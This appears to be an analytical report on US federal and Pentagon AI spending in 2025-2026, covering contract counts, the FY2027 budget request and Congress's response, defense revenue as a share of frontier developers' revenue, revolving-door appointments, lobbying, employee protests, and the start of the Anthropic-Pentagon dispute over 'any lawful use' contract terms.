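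The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has counted federal AI contracts three times. For the latest count, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched a private database for new contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. Each batch of contracts is labeled by the year of the report, not by when agencies signed the contracts.

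| Batch | Period covered | Contracts | Obligated | Potential value | Defense share of potential value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 76% |
| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 95% |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 98.9% |

Between the last two batches, obligated money grew almost elevenfold and potential value twentyfold. Part of the growth comes from the calendar, because the 2026 batch covers about 30 months and the 2024 batch only about 20. The monthly rates are:

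$$\frac{\$675\text{ million}}{20} \approx \$34\text{ million} \qquad \frac{\$7{,}200\text{ million}}{30} = \$240\text{ million}$$

So obligations grew about sevenfold per month, which is still very fast.

Contract ceilings have grown faster than the amounts agencies have committed to spend. Agencies had obligated 74 percent of the potential value in the 2022 batch, 15 percent in the 2024 batch and 8 percent in the 2026 batch. Some of the fall is because newer contracts have had less time to collect orders. But most of the potential value is in contracts that price each order separately, which can have enormous ceilings and few orders. If the $91.8 billion in potential value includes Anduril's Army contract, worth up to $20 billion, that contract's ceiling makes up more than a fifth of the total.

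The keyword search is also crude, because it would count a maintenance contract that mentions AI in passing and miss a purchase of Claude that the agency described as software licenses. The counts are inconsistent too. Denford and colleagues report 657 Pentagon contracts in 2024 but only 489 for the whole government in that batch, perhaps because they added the first two batches together for the Pentagon figure. The growth rates are therefore rough, but no plausible correction would turn growth this large into stagnation.

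Brookings did not separate frontier models from other AI, but the known direct awards suggest that frontier models are a very small part of the total. The four Pentagon awards of 2025 and Cyber Command's contract with OpenAI obligated about $11.5 million at signing, less than 0.2 percent of the $7.2 billion. Even the full $800 million in ceilings would be less than 1 percent of the $91.8 billion. The true share is probably higher, because the Pentagon also gets models through cloud companies and Palantir. But the $91.8 billion is still many times larger than the developers' stake.

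Denford and colleagues think the government is still experimenting with AI. Large contractors now hold most of the value, but 87 percent of vendors have only one or two contracts. Denford and colleagues' data also cover contracts rather than budget lines, so they don't show whether the spending will recur. An agency can sign a five-year contract without any assurance that Congress will fund the later years.

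### What the Pentagon asked for

On 21 April 2026 the Pentagon sent Congress the details of a $1.45 trillion request for fiscal 2027, 44 percent more than it had for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). About $1.1 trillion was discretionary. The other $350 billion was mandatory and would need another reconciliation law, following the one passed in 2025.

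The biggest new sums for AI and drones were all in the $350 billion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) groups $102.5 billion under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy":

- $53.6 billion for drones and defenses against them
- $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", mainly data centers and chips
- $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified
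- $500 million for the flagship AI projects in Hegseth's January memorandum

Jules Hurst, then the acting comptroller, said the department had put into the mandatory request "things that were kind of a one-time plus up" and wanted more flexibility over when to commit the money. Treating the spending as one-time makes some sense for a data center, which costs most at the start, but less sense for its chips, which go out of date within a few years, or for the staff and electricity it will need as long as it operates.

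### The drone money

The drone request was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which started in late 2025 with $225 million, Trimble reports in *Debrief*. Another $1.0 billion in discretionary money brought the group's 2027 request to $54.6 billion, about 240 times its starting amount.

Little of this money is related to frontier models. The Pentagon wanted $16.9 billion to buy drones, $14.4 billion to protect more than 250 sites against enemy drones, and $13.5 billion for logistics, including thousands of container platforms. Software that lets drones work together would get $4.5 billion, or 8 percent of the total. None of the public descriptions mentions general-purpose models, so a halt to scaling would not affect nearly all of this spending.

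The last $4.3 billion is small by comparison but would do the most to create a constituency. It would pay for what the department calls "institutions, personnel pipelines" and exercises, to produce operators, planners and commanders who work with autonomous systems. Officers who build careers in that specialty will want it to continue after the one-time money runs out. The department also describes its drone purchases as an "industrial demand signal", meant to convince manufacturers that more orders will follow. But these people and firms would have a stake in drones, and only an indirect one in better language models.

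### How big is the AI computing request?

The Pentagon complains that its offices buy graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models) in small, disconnected clusters. It wants to replace these clusters with a shared system that the government would mostly own. The plan includes regional computing centers in the United States and abroad, some facilities that contractors would own and run, and portable equipment for use in the field.

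Three different figures for this request are in circulation:

- $46.0 billion is the total for Sovereign AI Infrastructure in the mandatory budget overview.
- $29.5 billion is the amount for the "AI Arsenal" in the Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026), and it is the figure in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. It would pay for data centers secure enough for highly classified intelligence, and for the first GPUs and supercomputers to go in them.
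- $4.2 billion is a separate procurement line, also called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. The line had no money in 2025 or 2026.

The two smaller figures are probably parts of the largest. The justification book puts the $29.5 billion under the same heading as the $46.0 billion and makes the same complaint about scattered GPUs. The $4.2 billion has the same name as the larger request. It also fits the totals in the Department of War's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026), which show $39.4 billion in mandatory defense-wide procurement. The Office of the Secretary, whose account holds the AI Arsenal, takes $30.5 billion of that, which leaves $8.9 billion for all other lines. If both figures belong to the $46.0 billion, the rest is:

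$$\$46.0 - \$29.5 - \$4.2 = \$12.3\text{ billion}$$

That remainder would come from other accounts, such as research or operations. The overview does not break down the $46.0 billion by account, so this is an inference.

Some summaries use a still larger figure, $58.5 billion. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, it covers AI and joint command and control, the systems that link the services' sensors and commanders. MeriTalk reports that this total includes the $46 billion and also supports Maven.

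### A training core

The Pentagon says the regional centers would support a "strategic training core" as well as operations alongside the combatant commands. The training core is the part of the request most relevant to a halt, because a department that only runs models needs no training capacity.

The overview does not specify the size of the models that the core would train. If the Pentagon wants to adapt existing models to military data, or to train small specialized ones, a limit on the largest training runs would not hinder it. If it wants to train its own frontier models, a halt would leave government-owned facilities partly idle, and the officials in charge of them would have a reason to object.

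Chip suppliers and builders would get much of the $29.5 billion. If the government owned its computers, it could run whichever model it chose, including a downloadable one, and would depend less on the developers. But a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would support AI across the federal government, so it could also increase demand for the developers' models.

The request includes little money to sustain the AI Arsenal. The program falls within a procurement line for equipment bought by the Office of the Secretary, and its discretionary amount for 2027 is zero. The Pentagon's plan for the entire line, which also covers unrelated equipment, is $190 million in 2028 and no more than $438 million in any year through 2031. The four years after 2027 total about $1.2 billion, or 4 percent of the AI Arsenal request. Other accounts would normally pay for staff and electricity,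 and a later budget could add money for new chips, but the current plan does not set aside enough in this account to replace the chips in the data centers.

### "Irreversible momentum"

Budget officials sometimes hope that one-time money will make a program hard to stop. The mandatory budget overview states this hope unusually plainly for the Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense of the United States. The department asked for $17.1 billion for the program's main fund, saying the money would "create irreversible momentum" and "lock in progress" on work with long lead times.

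The phrase could just mean that engineers need a lot of money early on to order parts that take years to make. But the department was also telling Congress that one reason to approve the money was that the program would be harder to reverse afterwards. It did not say this about AI, where it wrote more mildly of building "enduring strategic advantage", but spending early would have a similar effect. Supporters of a half-built data center can argue for finishing it, just as Rockwell could point to the B-1's test aircraft.

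### Congress's answer

The $350 billion request was plausible, since the 2025 reconciliation law had provided about $152 billion for national defense. But several legislators whose approval it needed disliked the idea from the start. At an April hearing, Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee that drafts the defense spending bill, told Air Force officials he would put their priorities in the regular budget or a supplemental bill. In June, Novelly (2026) reported in *'A terrible risk'* that Senate appropriators were also doubtful about another reconciliation bill.

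By August three of the four defense committees had finished their bills, and none had taken up the $350 billion, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026). The biggest losses included the drone office's $54.6 billion and the $30.5 billion for the Office of the Secretary's equipment, which covers the AI Arsenal. Republicans were working on a smaller package with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions and cover other costs of the war in Iran.

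In November the prospects got worse. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" and that any smaller bill would have to deal with the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). On 23 November, Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reported that Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, thought Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation and that the final defense total would probably be closer to $1 trillion.

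Appropriators have a self-interested reason to oppose reconciliation, because the armed services committees write the defense part of those bills and the appropriators lose control of the money. Rogers's doubts are better evidence than theirs, because his committee would have gained power from the $350 billion and he still did not expect it to pass.

### What the Senate moved into the regular budget

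In mid-November, Senate appropriators released their own bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), which was still a draft for the committee's use. It moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into the regular budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee argued that "one-time infusions of cash" cannot achieve steady growth in weapons production and similar areas. Almost a year after the 2025 law passed, the Pentagon had obligated only half of the law's money. Continuing resolutions also extend most programs in the regular budget but not reconciliation funding.

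Golden Dome is a counterexample to the committee's last point. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that while the Pentagon was operating under a continuing resolution in November, the program's deputy director said work was going ahead on reconciliation money that officials had already committed. One-time money can therefore carry a program through a budget delay, as long as the money lasts.

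Comparing what the Pentagon asked for as one-time money with what the committee moved gives a rough measure of each program's support:

| Program | One-time request | Moved to the regular budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New multiyear munitions contracts | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion | 93% |
| Golden Dome | $17.5 billion | $9.4 billion | 54% |
| F-35 fighter | $13.0 billion | $5.7 billion | 44% |
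| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion | At most about $10 billion | At most 22% |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $53.6 billion | $3.0 billion | 6% |

By the committee's totals, the four other programs account for $58.7 billion of the $69 billion, so no more than about $10 billion can be for AI computing. The real figure is probably far lower, because the remainder also covers everything else the committee moved.

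Programs with factories and existing orders did much better than new ones, as the iron triangle would predict. But a simpler explanation for munitions is that US forces had used up many missiles in Iran and needed replacements. The drone office was also only about a year old, so the committee could reasonably doubt that it would spend $54 billion well. The share suggests who has support in Congress but doesn't prove why.

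The Republican-led committee's total of $1,073 billion is almost exactly what the President requested for the same accounts, so every extra dollar for missiles and drones means less for another program. The committee even cut the one-time request for the Golden Dome, which the Pentagon had hoped to make irreversible, by nearly half. It said that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the program (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). Moving $9.4 billion into the regular budget may still do more to make the Golden Dome permanent than $17 billion of one-time money would have.

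### The House bills and the authorization act

The House was no more generous to AI computing. In the defense authorization act, both the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved the drone office's $1.0 billion discretionary request, but the Congressional Research Service's comparison shows no amount for the AI Arsenal in either version. The House spending bill likewise funds the drone office's request and not the AI Arsenal. The committees did not need to reject money for the AI Arsenal, because the discretionary request included none, but they also chose not to add any.

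The Senate committee's version of the authorization act limits spending by the drone office and on Hegseth's travel until the Pentagon delivers reports that Congress had already required. Legislators sometimes do this to get an agency's attention, and it does not mean they want to close the office.

Neither chamber's version of the defense bill was law. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing it with the Senate committee's version (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

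House appropriators did show some interest in AI. The House Appropriations Committee said in its *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* that the bill advances the President's executive order on advanced AI innovation and security. The bill also calls for scrutiny of data centers proposed for military bases, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026). These data centers could eventually bring construction jobs to members' districts, but so far Congress has treated them partly as projects that need oversight.

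### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, has far more users than any other program covered here. It has 1.7 million users, about 57 percent of the department's workforce, while Maven has perhaps 80,000.

The user count is weak evidence of how much people depend on the chatbot. Someone who tried it once to shorten an email may count the same as a contracting officer who uses it all day. Palantir may have counted Maven's users the same way. The CDAO also has a reason to count generously because Hegseth tied future AI funding to usage.

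GenAI.mil may not need a large budget line to continue. If the Pentagon pays prices as close to zero as those the developers gave the General Services Administration, it can fund the service with a tiny share of a $1 trillion budget. The service's permanence would be tested if the companies raised prices and the department had to choose between paying much more and taking a familiar tool away from more than a million people.

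That choice would probably give GenAI.mil a budget line. Commanders would complain if they lost the tool, and members of Congress could easily defend it because it saves time on paperwork. But the budget line would pay for access to a good model, not necessarily a better one each year.

### Which programs pass the first two tests?

The first two tests of whether contracts would lead to political pressure were recurring funding and an office that would survive a change of secretary.

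Maven comes closest to passing both tests. The Pentagon asked for more than $1.5 billion in 2027 to widen access to it, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, and Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record. It also has a director, and the Pentagon has obligated money to it for years. But Congress had not finished the 2027 budget, so it is too early to call Maven permanent.

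Drones have a real budget, though it is a small fraction of what the Pentagon wanted. All the House and Senate bills that the Congressional Research Service compared supported the $1.0 billion request, and the Senate draft adds $3 billion. The drone office is less secure than the funding. Senate appropriators spread the added money across the services to make drones a priority for all of them, so much of it may build up the Army's and Navy's own programs instead of the office. Greenberg Traurig notes that Hegseth has also announced a new command for autonomous warfare. A command has a general or admiral, a staff and a place in the military hierarchy, so a later secretary would find it harder to close than an office within the Pentagon.

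Judged by its funding, AI computing is not a permanent part of the budget. It had nothing in the procurement lines for 2026, so a continuing resolution has no earlier amount to repeat. The AI Arsenal's request for 2027 was entirely one-time money, and Congress had not provided it. AI computing also has no dedicated office comparable to the drone group, and most of the people who would run the data centers have not been hired yet, so they cannot lobby for the program as its employees.

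The 2025 awards to the four developers are also weak evidence of permanence, because the amounts committed at signing were too small to support a program. The CDAO is permanent enough to manage whatever follows, but its work on frontier models depends more on the secretary's priorities than on any law Congress has passed.

The next chance for AI computing to become a recurring program is the fiscal 2028 budget, due in Congress by early February. If the Pentagon puts the data centers into its discretionary request, appropriators will decide on them each year alongside ships and aircraft. If it asks for one-time money a third time, the plan will again depend on a reconciliation bill.

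## Which companies and careers now depend on military AI?

Frontier models have no secure budget line yet, but firms and careers can come to depend on defense contracts long before Congress creates one. Palantir, the makers of autonomous weapons and many small start-ups already depend on these contracts. The four developers that won the Pentagon's 2025 awards do not, at least financially.

### What $200 million is worth to a developer

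If the Pentagon paid the full ceiling of the 2025 awards over two years, each of the four developers would receive:

$$\frac{\$200\text{ million}}{2\text{ years}} = \$100\text{ million a year} = \$25\text{ million a quarter}$$

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times its level a year earlier (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Anthropic's rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion over the same year (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took in $7.56 billion from its AI business, up from $813 million (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026).

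| Company | Revenue, third quarter 2025 | $25 million as a share | Revenue, third quarter 2026 | $25 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $3.4 billion | 0.7% | $10.0 billion | 0.25% |
| Anthropic | $1.4 billion | 1.8% | $17.0 billion | 0.15% |
| SpaceX's AI business | $0.8 billion | 3.1% | $7.6 billion | 0.33% |

The awards could have been worth a few percent of revenue to xAI and Anthropic when they signed. Commercial sales then grew so fast that the same awards would now be worth a third of one percent of revenue or less. The SpaceX figure probably understates xAI's dependence, because the revenue total includes rent from other companies for computing capacity and sales from Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX bought (Gerut 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). The awards would be an even smaller share of revenue for Google, because its parent company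 earns most of its money from advertising.

The awards look even smaller relative to what the developers spend. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so $25 million would cover about five hours of it. SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on equipment and buildings for AI in the same quarter. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing deals alone, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

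The long-term commitments are another two orders of magnitude larger. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had promised to buy an estimated $665 billion of computing power by 2030, according to 龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, a Chinese report based on OpenAI's disclosures to shareholders. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. The full $200 million award would cover 0.03 percent of OpenAI's commitment and 0.02 percent of Anthropic's. Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments, writes Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Even if the Pentagon spent a hundred times the award's ceiling, it would supply only a small part of that revenue.

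Investors also matter more to Anthropic than its defense contract does. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise at least $56 billion, 280 times the contract's $200 million ceiling.

This arithmetic leaves out some defense income. The developers also sell to the Pentagon through Palantir and the cloud companies, and in 2026 several signed agreements for classified networks whose value is secret. But the missing amounts would have to be very large to change the result. OpenAI reported revenue at a rate of about $50 billion a year for September, so the Pentagon would have to pay it $2.5 billion a year for defense to make up 5 percent. That is more than the roughly $1.5 billion the department requested to widen access to all of Maven in 2027.

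Anthropic's revenue grew after President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using its technology, from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply chain risk, which bars a supplier from defense work. Anthropic argued that the designation covered only the use of Claude within Pentagon contracts, so defense contractors could keep using it elsewhere. A company that depended on the Pentagon would have had much less room to refuse it.

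### Palantir, Anduril and the start-ups

Palantir earned $953 million of its $2.31 billion revenue from the US government in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina's *Palantir's US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (2026). That is 41 percent, including sales to civilian agencies. Adding foreign governments raises the share to about half, since 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the earnings call, puts commercial revenue at $1.17 billion.

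Palantir's revenue from the US government and its total revenue both grew by 96 percent over the year, so the government's share did not fall. American companies now bring Palantir more money than the US government does, and their share grew while the share from outside the United States shrank. Palantir would now survive losing its government work, because its commercial business alone is about as big as the whole company was a year earlier, but the loss would still be a disaster for shareholders.

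Anduril depends on governments because only they buy its weapons. Its ten-year Army contract would be worth $2 billion a year if the Army spent the full amount. In 2021 Lauren Dailey, who bought technology for the Pentagon's outpost in Silicon Valley, said in effect that the department was the only American buyer of missiles but "not even an important minority buyer" to Silicon Valley, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. That gave the Pentagon a lot of power over firms like Anduril and very little over firms like Google.

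Most defense start-ups resemble Anduril more than Google. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) writes that most of them depend on government contracts to earn the returns their investors expect, and that the sector still draws less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract dollars. The department signed contracts worth $415 billion in fiscal 2022, according to Chen and colleagues. If the total is still close to that, start-ups share at most about $4 billion a year. Venture capitalists put $49 billion into defense technology in 2025, up from $27 billion in 2024. The contract and investment figures don't cover exactly the same firms, but investors are clearly betting that the Pentagon will spend much more on start-ups than it does now.

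Some companies have rebuilt themselves around military drones. Sion Power, which made batteries for electric cars, changed its website in the first half of 2026 to offer products for military drones. Firms like this would lose a great deal if the Pentagon stopped buying drones, though very few of them depend on OpenAI training larger models.

### What developers may gain besides revenue

If the money is so small, the developers must want something else from the Pentagon or expect much more money later. Critics and supporters have suggested several benefits, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

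Access to classified networks is the best-documented benefit of defense contracts for AI developers, and the one most likely to turn into revenue. In spring 2026 Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and others signed agreements to put their AI on these networks. A developer that has already been approved has an advantage over rivals whenever an agency wants a model for secret work.

Developers may also gain data through their 2025 contracts or, in OpenAI's case, from Anduril. Nobody has shown that military data of this kind improved a commercial product. Chen and colleagues argue that data and testing in civilian and military work benefit each other, but in their best example the benefit goes from civilian to military work. In 2012 Google put Street View pictures of street names and traffic signs into CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. The people solving them helped label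 data for computer vision, which armed forces also use.

Military approval may also reassure other customers. The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, which lost that approval. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (The News International, 2026) reports similar wording about partners as well as customers. But companies that sell shares have a legal reason to list everything that could go wrong, and Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages. The quarterly figures show no sign so far of customers leaving in large numbers.

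The case that AI developers depend on loans and other public finance is weaker. Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026) argues that military subsidies, patronage and diplomatic help are "a vital hedge against dismal profits" for AI firms. Its examples are contracts and public investment funds, and most of the funds are European. None of the examples is a loan to OpenAI or Anthropic. It also relies on a 2025 study that found 95 percent of organisations had seen no return from generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's sales a year later. The argument fits OpenAI better, because it spent $34 billion in 2025 against $13 billion of revenue (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026). A company that far from profit might one day need a government that considers it too important to let fail.

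Political protection would matter most in a debate over a halt. Chen and colleagues think technology firms can shield themselves from oversight more easily as their business becomes entwined with national security. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that leading AI companies have presented too much regulation as "a national security liability". One result may be the 2026 executive order that asks, but does not require, developers to let the government review new models for 30 days before release. The White House had floated a stronger version, but President Trump signed the softer one after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, adjusted and approved it.

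Anthropic is again the counterexample, since its early work for the intelligence agencies did not protect it when it disagreed with the Pentagon. In June 2026 it also had to take its two newest models offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, which Fortune (2026) counted as the second federal blacklisting in a few months. The models came back online on 1 July. Defense work seems to protect a company only while the company gives the government what it wants. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have watched this happen and have probably learned that they would lose more by leaving than the contracts are worth.

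### Who moves between the firms and the government

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led both the National Security Agency (NSA) and U.S. Cyber Command, sits on OpenAI's board. OpenAI recruited him before it won its $3.5 million contract from Cyber Command. Poulson asked OpenAI whether it had taken steps to address a real or perceived conflict of interest, and the company did not respond. No public evidence shows that Nakasone was involved in the contract, which is worth less than an hour of OpenAI's revenue. His knowledge of how officials at the NSA and Cyber Command think is probably worth far more to the company than the contract.

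In June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as officers in its reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, who had already left OpenAI. Bosworth's position was the most awkward. A month earlier, Meta and Anduril had announced that they would develop equipment for soldiers together, starting with the augmented-reality headset that Microsoft had first built, and the Army would decide whether to buy it. Weil has since moved to Meta, presumably keeping his connection to the Army.

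Several senior officials came from the industry or its investors, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists:

- Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in companies with Pentagon contracts.
- Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary, used to work at Anduril.
- Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, was an executive at Scale AI.
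- Michael Dodd, the assistant secretary for critical technologies, is also a venture capital adviser. He told companies that if they moved quickly, "the Department's checkbook is open".

Christian Brose went the opposite way, from running the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee to being Anduril's chief strategy officer. Anthropic hired a former Palantir employee, Steve Sloss, to sell to the intelligence agencies. People like Sloss, and the engineers OpenAI has placed with military units, have careers that depend fully on military AI, but there can't be many of them at companies this size.

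Advisers have a looser connection to military AI. In summer 2026 the Pentagon appointed 15 members to its Defense Policy Board, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the defense technology investor Blake Masters and Theo Wold of Palantir. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had earlier headed two government advisory bodies, and in that role he recommended wider use of other transaction agreements and more spending on military AI. Critics complained that he was investing in AI start-ups at the same time.

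None of this proves that anyone steered a contract. The Army gave Anduril the $20 billion agreement, for example, but there is no public evidence that Obadal took part in the decision. The Pentagon also has good reason to hire people who understand software, after decades of buying it badly. The effect on policy is probably more general, because someone who has built a career in defense technology, and may return to it, is unlikely to think the Pentagon should buy less of it.

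### What the conflict-of-interest rules cover

The main federal rule is section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a criminal law that forbids executive branch officials to take part in a "particular matter" in which they, a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer have a financial interest. An official with a conflict can sell the investment, stay out of the decision or ask for a waiver. The law applies to reserve officers while they serve, so Bosworth could not legally help choose the headset without a waiver.

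The rule works well for a single contract but badly for broad policy, because a decision that affects a large and varied group of companies does not usually count as a particular matter. An adviser with shares in ten AI start-ups may therefore be free to argue that the whole department should buy more AI. The developers' 2025 contracts have the same gap, since they let the developers comment on the Pentagon's strategy.

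Section 208 also does not cover an adult child's investments or apply to the president. Reflection AI, a young developer, was among the companies that signed agreements for classified networks in 2026. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner at 1789 Capital, one of Reflection's investors, and led its investment in the company. The Bulletin's reporters treated this as a warning sign, but the law does not cover it.

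Other rules limit what officials may do after they leave government. A retired general of Nakasone's rank may not lobby the Pentagon for two years, but he can join a contractor's board the day he retires and tell the company what he knows, apart from secrets.

### Lobbying and campaign money

The nine AI firms in the Bulletin's analysis spent an amount on defense lobbying equal to about 0.1 percent of what the Pentagon had earmarked for them. They and their employees also gave about 60 percent more in 2024 than in 2022 to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy. Some of that rise may be because 2024 was a presidential election year.

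The firms' requests are easier to trace than what the money bought. They most consistently asked for faster and looser purchasing. Sankar told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the Pentagon should be more comfortable with other transaction agreements. A software industry coalition wrote to the Armed Services Committee with the same complaint that year, and Andreessen's firm promoted the agreements in 2025. Hegseth has since made them the default for software and abolished the process for setting detailed requirements, which start-ups had blamed for delays.

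The companies got nearly everything on this list. But it is hard to say how much of it was their doing, because many Pentagon officials had wanted the same changes for years. Ash Carter, President Obama's defense secretary, went to Stanford in 2015 to win back Silicon Valley, and Dailey, an Army official, spotted the 2016 change to the law on prototypes.

Nothing on the list concerns training larger models. The lobbying adds to organised advocacy for defense technology, and only indirectly to advocacy for scaling.

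### A vendor asks for its own budget line

The most explicit request for a permanent AI budget came from Onebrief, a small firm that sells AI-assisted planning software to several combatant commands. In June 2026 President Trump issued two directives ordering national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The next month, Onebrief's Adam Lackey pointed out in War on the Rocks, a magazine for defense specialists, that the directives came with no dedicated money.

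The Pentagon pays for most of the software its commands use out of its operations and maintenance accounts, which also fund training, repairs and flying hours. The war in Iran had drained those accounts, and the Navy was already cutting exercises and recruit training, so an AI planning tool had to compete with fuel for money. Congress had created a separate appropriation for software, but only as a limited pilot.

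On 24 June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, including $67.1 billion for defense. The closest item to AI software in the request was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without details. Lackey wanted Congress to add "an explicit line for AI software procurement". According to the article, Onebrief has a commercial interest in the funding but would make the same case if its competitors got the orders.

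Lackey was asking for a budget line that an office and a group of suppliers can defend, which is the first step in creating a constituency. The complaint is reasonable, since it makes little sense to order commands to use software and then take away the account that pays for it. The disclosure is also more than many advocates of defense spending offer. But a line in an emergency bill would provide money only once.

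The article is better evidence of the industry's weakness than of its power, because a well-connected industry would already have the line and would not need to ask for it in a magazine. Onebrief, like Palantir, also benefits mainly from commands buying its software, not from larger models.

### The employees who objected

Some of the people who build the models have opposed military work. Vanessa Moran left Google in August 2025, after the company dropped its ban on building AI for weapons. She told the Bulletin that Google's turn to military work had made her "despondent" and that its leaders no longer even tried to pretend they were following their principles.

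After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public in early 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and about a hundred from OpenAI signed an open letter. A caption in the Bulletin's article puts the total in the thousands, so the number may have grown. The signers asked their leaders to stand together and refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They did not ask their companies to give up military work, so their demand was much narrower than the one in 2018, when Google's staff wanted the company out of Project Maven altogether.

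Google and OpenAI signed their agreements for classified networks that spring anyway. OpenAI said its technology would not be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. This is close to what the letter demanded, and pressure from staff may have helped, but outsiders can't check the promise. In March OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. As Poulson notes, OpenAI had an active contract with Cyber Command at the time, and Nakasone had led both Cyber Command and the NSA.

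Even the 2018 victory was limited, because Palantir, Anduril, Amazon and later Anthropic continued the work that Google gave up. Staff can stop their own company, but the Pentagon can buy from another. In 2026, employees of two rival companies tried to solve this with a joint letter, but it failed when both companies signed with the Pentagon.

OpenAI employees are backing the Guardrails Alliance, a political action committee that campaigns for stronger AI regulation. A company has less control over a committee that can spend money to elect members of Congress than over a staff petition, which it can ignore. Defense contractors have used election spending to protect their programs for decades.

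## What did the Pentagon's break with Anthropic show?

On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration cut off Anthropic, whose model Claude was then doing all of Maven's language-model work. US forces began bombing Iran the next day, reportedly with Claude's help. If being hard to do without gives a supplier power over the Pentagon, Anthropic should have had the most power in those weeks.

### "Any lawful use"

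The Pentagon and Anthropic had been at odds since fall 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth made this a general policy in his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Officials had 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

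He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks this requirement covers technical guardrails as well as contract terms (*Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026). On that reading, a supplier could sign the clause and still break the policy if its model refused a lawful request. The General Services Administration has since proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies.

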